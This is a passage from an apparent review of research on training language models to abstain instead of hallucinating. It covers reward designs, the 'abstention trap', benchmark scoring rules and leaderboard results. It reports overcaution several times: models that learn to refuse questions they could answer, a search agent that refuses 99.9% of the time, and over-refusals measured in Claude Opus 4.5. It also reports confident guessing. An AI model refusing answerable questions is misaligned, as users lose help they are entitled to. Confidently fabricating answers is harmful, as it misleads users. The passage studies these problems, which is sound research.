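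That is the right lesson for those questions, but a general tendency to abstain also affects questions the model can answer, much as refusals spread in supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers updated the model on 64 questions at a time, it soon abstained on all of them. Every response then got the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With larger batches, accuracy also dropped early on, but less severely.

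### Why the learning signal disappears

In August 2026 came a proof that this can happen even without GRPO's normalisation. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a model that first decides whether to answer, with probability s. Training adjusts an underlying score that determines s. The effect of the reward on that score is proportional to

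s × (1 − s) × expected gain from answering

When the model answers half of the time, s(1 − s) is 0.25. When it answers one question in 10,000, the factor is about 0.0001, so training barely changes the score even if answering would earn a high reward.

The KL penalty's pull towards the model's original behaviour fades at the same time, because its gradient with respect to the score contains the same factor, s(1 − s). Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would keep the pull strong, but reinforcement learning for language models doesn't normally use that version.

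The models in the analysis collapse only when three conditions hold. First, answering every question would lose points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below L/(1 + L). Second, the decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range. Third, the model can choose to abstain during training.

Suppose the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, which limits it to the easy half. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the pressure to stop answering is over seven times as strong as the pressure to continue. If training adjusts the model's general willingness to answer, the model will answer fewer easy questions as well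 as fewer hard ones. The average reward would still rise from about −1.5 towards zero, which would look like steady improvement to a developer watching the reward curve. In a simulation with these accuracies and a good internal signal of difficulty, the trained policy answered no questions, although the best policy answered 46.9% of them.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mixture built to meet the first condition. On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

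The collapse can reverse. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, but after about 6,000 updates it recovered and answered most of the easy questions again. That was a single run, and few developers would wait that long. The experiments also limited the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing. It is less clear what happens when models can refuse in their own words, and the proof doesn't strictly cover a standard transformer.

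GRPO's normalisation also removes the effect of the penalty's size once the model rarely answers. A group of eight responses then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who set the penalty to 9 to get a threshold of 90% would encourage the model to answer questions that it gets right only 60% of the time.

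TruthRL probably avoided these problems because its penalty for a wrong answer was already 1 and its training questions were easy enough. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B with documents got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so answering everything gained points. On NQ, where Gao and colleagues saw the same reward lead to collapse, the model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. Granite also fits this pattern.

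### When accuracy improves in time

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study training that gives a fixed reward for a response that nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and a larger reward for a correct answer. They predict that the model will keep answering if its accuracy times the larger reward exceeds the fixed one. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so it should keep answering as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. In seven settings, including this one, no run that met this condition collapsed into withholding answers. A model that starts slightly short of it sometimes keeps answering too, because its average accuracy can rise during training.

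When attempting an answer initially earns slightly less on average than a fixed reward, the model has to improve before it learns to always take the fixed reward. The clearest test used logic puzzles, in which the model could make an unproved claim for a fixed reward or attempt an answer that a program checked. When attempts initially earned 95% as much as the fixed reward, the share of attempts fell at first but recovered to 68–85% in all four runs. The researchers then replaced the program with random rewards given at the model's original success rate, so that better attempts earned nothing extra, and the share of attempts collapsed in all four runs. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward for attempts and reducing it once the model has improved.

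### Rewards that depend on the question

KARL is designed to avoid the abstention trap by setting the reward separately for each group of responses to a question. If at least one response in the group is correct, the model evidently has some chance of answering the question, so correct answers earn 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain correctness reward, which gives neither errors nor abstentions an advantage in groups that contain only those two. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions.

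| Method, tested on NQ | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Llama-3.1-8B wrong | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Qwen2.5-7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 44.5% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

KARL gave more correct answers and fewer errors than the untrained models. It also gave more correct answers than TruthRL's reward, but more errors too. With an error penalty of 1, KARL scored 26.0 against 23.4 for TruthRL's reward on Llama, and 2.1 against 6.8 on Qwen. This may be because one lucky guess makes a whole group of attempts count as answerable. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, eight attempts will include a correct one 57% of the time, and abstaining then earns no more reward than an error.

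The mixture of rewards in the first stage is important. When that stage used only the correctness reward, the model completely stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reward.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps TruthRL's rewards but adjusts the advantage of abstaining after normalisation. It adds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. In the earlier group with two correct and four wrong answers, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.30 to 0.63. With four correct and two wrong, it lowers the advantage from −0.30 to −0.63. The adjustment always has the same sign as the original advantage, so the threshold stays at 50%. It also strengthens the push towards abstention in groups with no correct answers, and that push causes the abstention trap.

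TIAR's gains over TruthRL were small. With Llama-3.1-8B, it balanced warranted and unwarranted abstentions better on 17 of 31 test sets, and average accuracy was nearly the same (72.6% against 72.7%). These results come from a single training run. Many of the test questions can't be answered by anyone, for example because they rest on a false premise, so the results show little about whether a model recognises facts it hasn't stored.

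### Search agents that give up

A search agent, a model that looks for information in several steps before answering, is especially prone to learning to refuse, because refusing lets it skip the searches. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. When refusing also earned 0, the agent got 49.3% right and refused 1.7% of the time. Raising the reward for refusing to 0.05 made it refuse 99.9% of the time.

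The agent apparently learned to refuse before it learned to answer, although by the threshold rule a reward of 0.05 for refusing should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. Groups without a correct answer would have been common early in training because the agent first had to learn how to search. In a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, normalisation gives the refusal an advantage of 2.65 whether it earns 0.05 or 0.9.

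Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of successful searches prevented the total collapse. Zhang and colleagues then made the refusal reward depend on how often an earlier version of the agent had answered each question correctly:

refusal reward = 1 − (success rate)^0.2

The agent earns a reward of 0.02 for refusing a question with a success rate of 90%, and 0.45 for refusing one with a success rate of 5%. An adjustment lowers the reward whenever the agent refuses more often than expected. The exponent, called the courage factor, controls how cautious the agent becomes.

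| Refusal reward, after fine-tuning | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Based on difficulty | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The difficulty-based reward avoided about as many errors as the fixed one and kept four more correct answers per hundred questions, but it requires an extra pass through the training questions to estimate success rates.

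### Full credit for "I don't know"

A more radical option is to reward abstention as highly as a correct answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which checks a whole response against retrieved web pages. The response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

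If correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, the threshold rule implies that a model should answer only when it is certain. A KL penalty on drift from the original model keeps it from always abstaining, because the penalty favours keeping correct answers and abstentions in their original proportions. If the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75% of the time and abstains 5% of the time, the ideal result is to remove the wrong answers and keep the 4 to 1 ratio of correct answers to abstentions. A real network can't make such a precise correction for each question.

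Qwen3-8B's errors on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, errors fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct answers from about 49% to 44%. When the researchers told the model to give its best guess, it was as accurate as before on both tests, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. Its average score on ten tests of general ability was slightly higher, at 62.2 compared with 61.6.

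In biographies, the average number of claims the model made fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed. The all-or-nothing reward worked better than a reward for the share of claims that the sources supported. Under the share-based reward, the model's statements became vaguer, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

The balance depends on the strength of the KL penalty. When the penalty was too weak, the model gave very short, uninformative responses. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. This rule may have mattered as much as the penalty, which can lose its effect once a model has almost stopped answering.

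### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the application hides answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Since the model can't abstain during training, it can't learn to abstain on every question.

The model's reported confidence, c, needs a score that rewards accurate reports. A common choice is the Brier score, here 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and 1 − c² for a wrong one. Used alone, it can favour wrong answers over uncertain ones. A model that is right 30% of the time and accurately reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it could score a perfect 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0. The reward therefore has to include a term for correctness too.

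Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If c is the model's stated confidence, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p does best by reporting p, which gives it an expected reward of p², so greater accuracy always increases its reward. But when p is close to zero, p² is almost flat, and improving adds very little reward. Che and colleagues therefore give correctness more weight than calibration.

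With this change, Qwen2.5-1.5B was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers measured confidence with a small classifier attached to the model's internal state. Confidence stated in words might not work as well.

Another experiment supports keeping the decision to abstain outside the answering model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of reinforcement learning with a separately trained selector, using Qwen3-14B. The selector learned to predict which answers were likely to be right from 8,000 of the model's answers. The baseline asked the original model whether each answer was true and adjusted the model's confidence to match its past accuracy.

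On TriviaQA, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the baseline, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per hundred questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with four or five errors in both cases. None of the reinforcement learning variants consistently improved the results, but each trained on only 504 questions, so larger runs might turn out differently. The selector, which Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, scored below a system that always abstained on questions from NQ.

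### Confidence targets in the prompt

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model to answer above one confidence threshold, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different thresholds. Stating the threshold in the question, as some researchers have proposed for tests, would let one model serve both. An earlier attempt to train such a model failed because it abstained equally often whatever threshold it was given. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the way GRPO normalises rewards within each group of sampled answers. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so normalising them produced the same advantages for every threshold.

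Their method, published in October 2026, no longer divides by the standard deviation, so the penalty matters again. But a target of 90% requires a penalty of 9, and such large values can make training unstable. For high targets, they therefore gradually shrink all the rewards during training. At 90%, a correct answer initially earns 1 and an error −9, and by the end they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The threshold stays the same because the ratio between the two rewards doesn't change.

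Across eight tests, Qwen3-4B abstained on an average of about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When the researchers restored the normalisation, the target stopped having any effect.

The method worked much better for mathematics than for recalling facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. That implies about 9% of the answers it gave were right, hardly more than the 8.3% it got right when it had to answer everything. It abstained more than a model trained only for correctness, but it seems to have been poor at picking out the facts it knew. RLCR did no better at meeting the targets on this test, and always abstaining would have scored higher than either method.

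### What the fewer errors cost

The table compares the methods with separate figures for correct and wrong answers. The starting point is the original model with the option to abstain, except in the last two rows, where the starting points are the agent trained without a refusal reward and the baseline confidence filter, respectively. The last column gives the error penalty L above which the change from the starting point is worthwhile.

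| Method and test | Correct | Wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed abstention reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B, medical exams | 65.4% → 48.0% | 27.3% → 10.3% | 1.02 |
| TruthRL, Llama-3.1-8B, four tests without documents | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 0.03 |
| KARL, Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | 38.7% → 42.7% | 55.3% → 16.7% | none |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 0.05 |
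| Difficulty-based reward, search agent | 55.2% → 52.9% | 43.6% → 27.9% | 0.15 |
| Separate selector, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 16% → 26% | 5% → 4% | none |

The rows come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that errors can fall a lot with very few correct answers lost. The exception is the fixed reward of 0.3, where errors fell mostly because the model answered fewer questions.

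KARL and TruthRL look less favorable when compared with training for correctness alone. KARL produces 13.6 fewer correct answers and 27 fewer errors per hundred questions on NQ, and TruthRL produces 5.7 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer errors. Part of the loss in correct answers is unavoidable, because a model that always guesses will sometimes be right by luck.

Forcing a trained model to answer shows whether it has lost knowledge or is only withholding it. By this test, training with Binary RAR preserved knowledge, and the models trained with confidence targets scored within about half a percentage point of those trained only for correctness. Even the model that Che and colleagues had trained to abstain almost every time could still answer the easy questions when forced to. In these experiments, models lost correct answers mostly by refusing questions they could have answered, and a better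 reward or a separate selector could in principle recover those answers.

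## Tests that count only correct answers, and tests that penalise errors

A developer who has trained a model to abstain must still choose whether to release that version or one that guesses. Benchmark scores strongly influence that choice, and most benchmarks count "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues think this is why hallucination persists although researchers know many ways to reduce it. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included "I don't know" or a request for more context.

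### How a benchmark shapes a model

During development, a company tries out different data, network designs and training methods, and tends to keep whatever scores best on a benchmark. After many such choices, the model suits the benchmark's scoring rule, an effect similar to that of a reward in reinforcement learning, although the benchmark never adjusts the model's parameters directly. If the scoring rule counts only correct answers, it favours versions that guess.

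The argument is plausible, but the *Nature* article contains no data on how companies choose between versions. Its evidence is indirect. For example, SimpleQA's designers did not intend accuracy to be the headline result, yet companies often report it that way, as Google did when it launched Gemini 3.

Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in 2025 to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), each use their own benchmark. Nine of the ten benchmarks covered give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

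Unlike tests that count only correct answers, WildBench uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a partly invented answer. Automatic graders can make this worse because they sometimes mark long, incorrect responses as correct.

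Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM's larger collection includes some tests that reward abstention. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But such tests rarely appear in the summaries that people read.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which doesn't measure hallucination either. A model can answer every question wrongly and still have a calibration error of zero, if it reports 0% confidence each time. If it answered every question correctly at that same confidence, its error would be the highest possible.

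Jackson and colleagues also argue that leaving errors unpenalised encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. But they distinguish factual questions from tasks such as programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Running a faulty program often reveals the fault, whereas a made-up birthday looks the same as a real one. The case for changing the scoring is therefore stronger for some of the ten benchmarks than for others.

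### A consistency check that lowers accuracy

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. The program returned the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" if they didn't.

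The article gives each model's accuracy and its score with an error penalty of 1. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, which gives these results per hundred questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 0.41 |
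| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 0.30 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the four models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It is worthwhile for all four if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

### Stating the penalty in the question

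Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which add the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, for instance, the model would be told that an error loses as much as a correct answer earns, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, it would be told to make its best guess. The aim is for one model to do well on both kinds of test, much as students guess more in exams than in everyday life.

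They repeated the experiment with the rule stated. Each cell in this table gives the score without the consistency check, then with it:

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
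| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Once the question included the rule, the check helped every model at both penalties, and also at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while scoring by ordinary accuracy discourages it.

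The table supports a slightly narrower conclusion. With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so penalising errors was enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule made the difference only when there was no penalty, and in that case the researchers also changed the method. Abstaining would have been pointless, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of withholding both. The gain of one or two points shows that a second attempt helps a little with guessing, but not that withholding answers can raise accuracy.

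Stating the rule also raised GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18, without any consistency check. It exposed over-refusal in Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess. The model had been abstaining on about 33% of questions, so roughly a quarter of those abstentions were probably over-refusals, including some it would have got right by luck.

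This scoring can also reveal overconfidence, because a model that accurately estimated its chances of being right would never have a negative average score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

The main objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that users rarely say how much an error would harm them. A model could learn to follow a stated rule but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Test designers could instead keep the rule hidden and set a penalty to suit each question. The penalty would be higher for overestimating how many people a lift can carry, which could be dangerous, than for inventing a meaning for an acronym, which does little harm. Such a test would measure whether a model can judge what is at stake, but its designers would have to agree on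 how harmful each error is. Neither version deals with responses such as "I would guess 1912", which fall between answering and abstaining.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers without stating the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web access and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

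A second model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. Jackson and colleagues calculate three measures from the numbers of correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and unattempted (a) questions:

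accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Multiplying the hallucination rate by (1 − accuracy) gives errors as a share of all questions.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, models' accuracy and hallucination rates seemed to vary largely independently. Among open-weight models, those with more parameters answered more questions correctly, as one would expect if they could store more facts, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 was more than twice as accurate but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both slightly more accurate.

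### Leading models in spring 2026

*Nature* published the article by Kalai and colleagues online on 22 April 2026. The next day, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, meaning it guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer. It still ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

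The leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintained at the time lists net scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores and the hallucination rates together determine the models' accuracy and the share of all questions they got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which reported a fall of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the figures are for the original version of the test.

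| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, 37 per hundred questions compared with 49. It answered more questions correctly, which left fewer for it to get wrong.

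The two Gemini models are the most informative pair. Per hundred questions, the later one gave about one fewer correct answer and made about 17 fewer errors, which is worthwhile for almost any error penalty. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compares well with GPT-5.5, with two fewer correct answers and 15 fewer errors.

The only real trade-off is between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude gave about ten fewer correct answers and about three fewer wrong ones, so it would be preferable only if the penalty for an error were more than roughly three times the credit for a correct answer.

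### Results from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

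Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's new model, then available only to selected users, had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Voss treats 4.2% as a share of all factual questions, which overstates the errors. If the model got at least 45% right and 4.2% of the rest wrong, it got at most 2.3% of all questions wrong.

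Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* confirms the low rate, giving 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced a month earlier. When Argon came out, before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) already attributed part of its improvement to fewer hallucinations, so the new questions are unlikely to explain most of the difference from Google's earlier models.

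LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that knows little can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on AA-Omniscience when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared in October, but Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it. At its highest setting, Claude has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, far above Gemini's 4%.

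The two models balance recall and caution differently. Claude holds the top three places on the leaderboard at different settings, so Gemini's net score at the medium setting can't be above 64, the third-highest score. That puts Gemini's accuracy between 45% and about 66%. Claude therefore gives at least 13 more correct answers per hundred questions, and about ten more wrong ones. Gemini becomes preferable once the penalty for an error exceeds a threshold between 1.2 and 3.5 times the credit for a correct answer, depending on Gemini's exact accuracy.

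Across models, higher recall doesn't require more errors. Claude Fable 5.2, on a test that is harder for most models, answers a much larger share of questions correctly than GPT-5.5 did in April and gives about a third as many wrong answers. The trade-off appears mainly among the best models at a given time, whose developers can no longer reduce errors without losing some correct answers.

### What the general ranking rewards

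Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests change little as long as the main rankings reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly acted on this argument by including AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index. Accuracy on the test now makes up 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) makes up another 5%.

These weights can set a sensible threshold for answering. Suppose a model answers 50 of every 100 questions correctly, answers two wrongly and abstains on the other 48. One more correct answer would add about 0.10 points to the index, and one more error would subtract about 0.10. The model therefore gains by answering only if it is at least about 51% likely to be right.

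The threshold varies between models, though, and for some it makes no sense. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong. If it answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 errors would be divided by 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21. It would gain 0.10 points from accuracy and lose 0.14 from the hallucination rate. A scoring rule that lowers a model's rank for answering one more question correctly is a poor target for training. The net score doesn't have this problem, because a correct answer adds one point whatever else the model does.

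Longer tasks need a different kind of penalty, since a report or legal brief contains many claims. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs separately from the index, gives models 120 tasks that a lawyer might do. Three judges check each document against a list of requirements and against the source documents. A document that meets every requirement but contains one material hallucination gets no credit.

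This discourages a model from padding its work with doubtful claims. It works less well when the task requires a fact the model doesn't have. Leaving the fact out also scores zero, so the model loses nothing by inventing it and might guess correctly. To reward abstention in long tasks, a test would have to give some credit for a document that is incomplete but accurate.

### Whether the limit is policy or capacity

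A model may answer wrongly because it can't tell that it lacks a fact, or because its training has taught it to answer anyway. A large fall in errors with little loss of recall suggests that the model had made many of them because it was trained to answer even when it could tell that it lacked the fact.

The two Gemini models from early 2026 illustrate this. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro had given its correct and incorrect answers the same confidence, like the facts and false claims that share a score in Guo and Li's theorem. Any policy based on that confidence would have withheld the same proportion of each. Cutting errors from 39 to 22 per hundred questions would then have reduced correct answers from 56 to about 32, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55 right. Google may also have improved the model's knowledge, but that improvement would have had to make up for more than 20 lost answers.

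The consistency check provides cleaner evidence because it doesn't change the model's parameters. It removed 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on SimpleQA and only 14% of its correct answers. The model gave different answers to the same question more often when it was wrong, so it had information about its own reliability that its single answers didn't reflect. With the check, nine errors per hundred questions remained, and some of those may be falsehoods that the model can't distinguish from facts.

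All of this is consistent with the memory theorem, which sets a minimum false-positive rate for a given recall and memory budget. A model that makes more errors than the minimum can improve without extra memory. A model with limited memory could also, in principle, combine moderate accuracy with very few errors, as Gemini 4 Carbon does. In the earlier example with 5 bits per birthday, a model could answer 59% of questions correctly and make no errors if it could tell which birthdays it had stored.

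These benchmarks also cannot test the theorem directly. Nobody outside the companies knows how many bits per fact the models hold. The theorem also concerns how often a model accepts false claims, while AA-Omniscience records only the false answers a model gives to questions. A model that declines to give Mia Holdner's birthday might still agree when a user suggests August 29.

An open rubric with no penalty for errors would help to show how much of Gemini 4 Carbon's caution is over-refusal. If its accuracy hardly rose when told to guess, it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer. A rise like Claude Opus 4.5's nine points would mean that, in keeping its hallucination rate low, Gemini 4 Carbon had also declined a substantial number of questions it would have answered correctly.

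## Whether training should put more weight on rejection

Several researchers want developers to penalise false claims more heavily, but they propose different changes. In its 2025 article, OpenAI proposed that tests penalise confident errors more than uncertainty and give partial credit for expressing uncertainty appropriately. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the underlying paper, said in a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI that post-training should penalise errors more than "I don't know". Both proposals would teach a model to hold back answers it is unsure of. Guo and Li instead recommend giving the rejection of non-facts more weight in the loss, which would teach a model to mark particular claims as untrue.

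### What a wrong answer costs

All of this assumes that a wrong answer leaves people worse off than no answer. Some of the best evidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong.

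People with access to this advice almost stopped declining to answer. They were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made people follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people without it. A false answer can therefore replace a user's own "I don't know", or a correct answer the user would have given. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments measure the harm of bad answers and not the overall effect of using AI.

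The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a model's answers more if it sometimes declines to answer. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants did not seem to think an AI was more confident in its answers when it refused some questions. They also rated hallucinations as more confident than refusals.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Zalmanson, 2026) found that the effect of abstention on whether people accept advice depends on the user. People made repeated financial decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only sometimes. Selective advice increased acceptance among people with high perceived expertise but tended to reduce it among people with low perceived expertise. Abstention may therefore lead the people who know least about a subject to ignore a model's good advice, even though they may need its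 caution most.

### A decision with 4 bits per fact

How much recall a developer should give up depends on how harmful errors are and on what users ask. Suppose a model has 4 bits of memory per arbitrary fact, and users ask it to check equal numbers of facts and non-facts. Each fact it accepts adds 1 to its score, and each non-fact it accepts subtracts L. The table shows three points on the memory-error frontier, with the total score for 100 facts and 100 non-facts.

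| Recall | Non-facts accepted | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 5 | Score at L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.25% | 94 | 69 | −25 |
| 90% | 3.2% | 87 | 74 | 26 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 48 |

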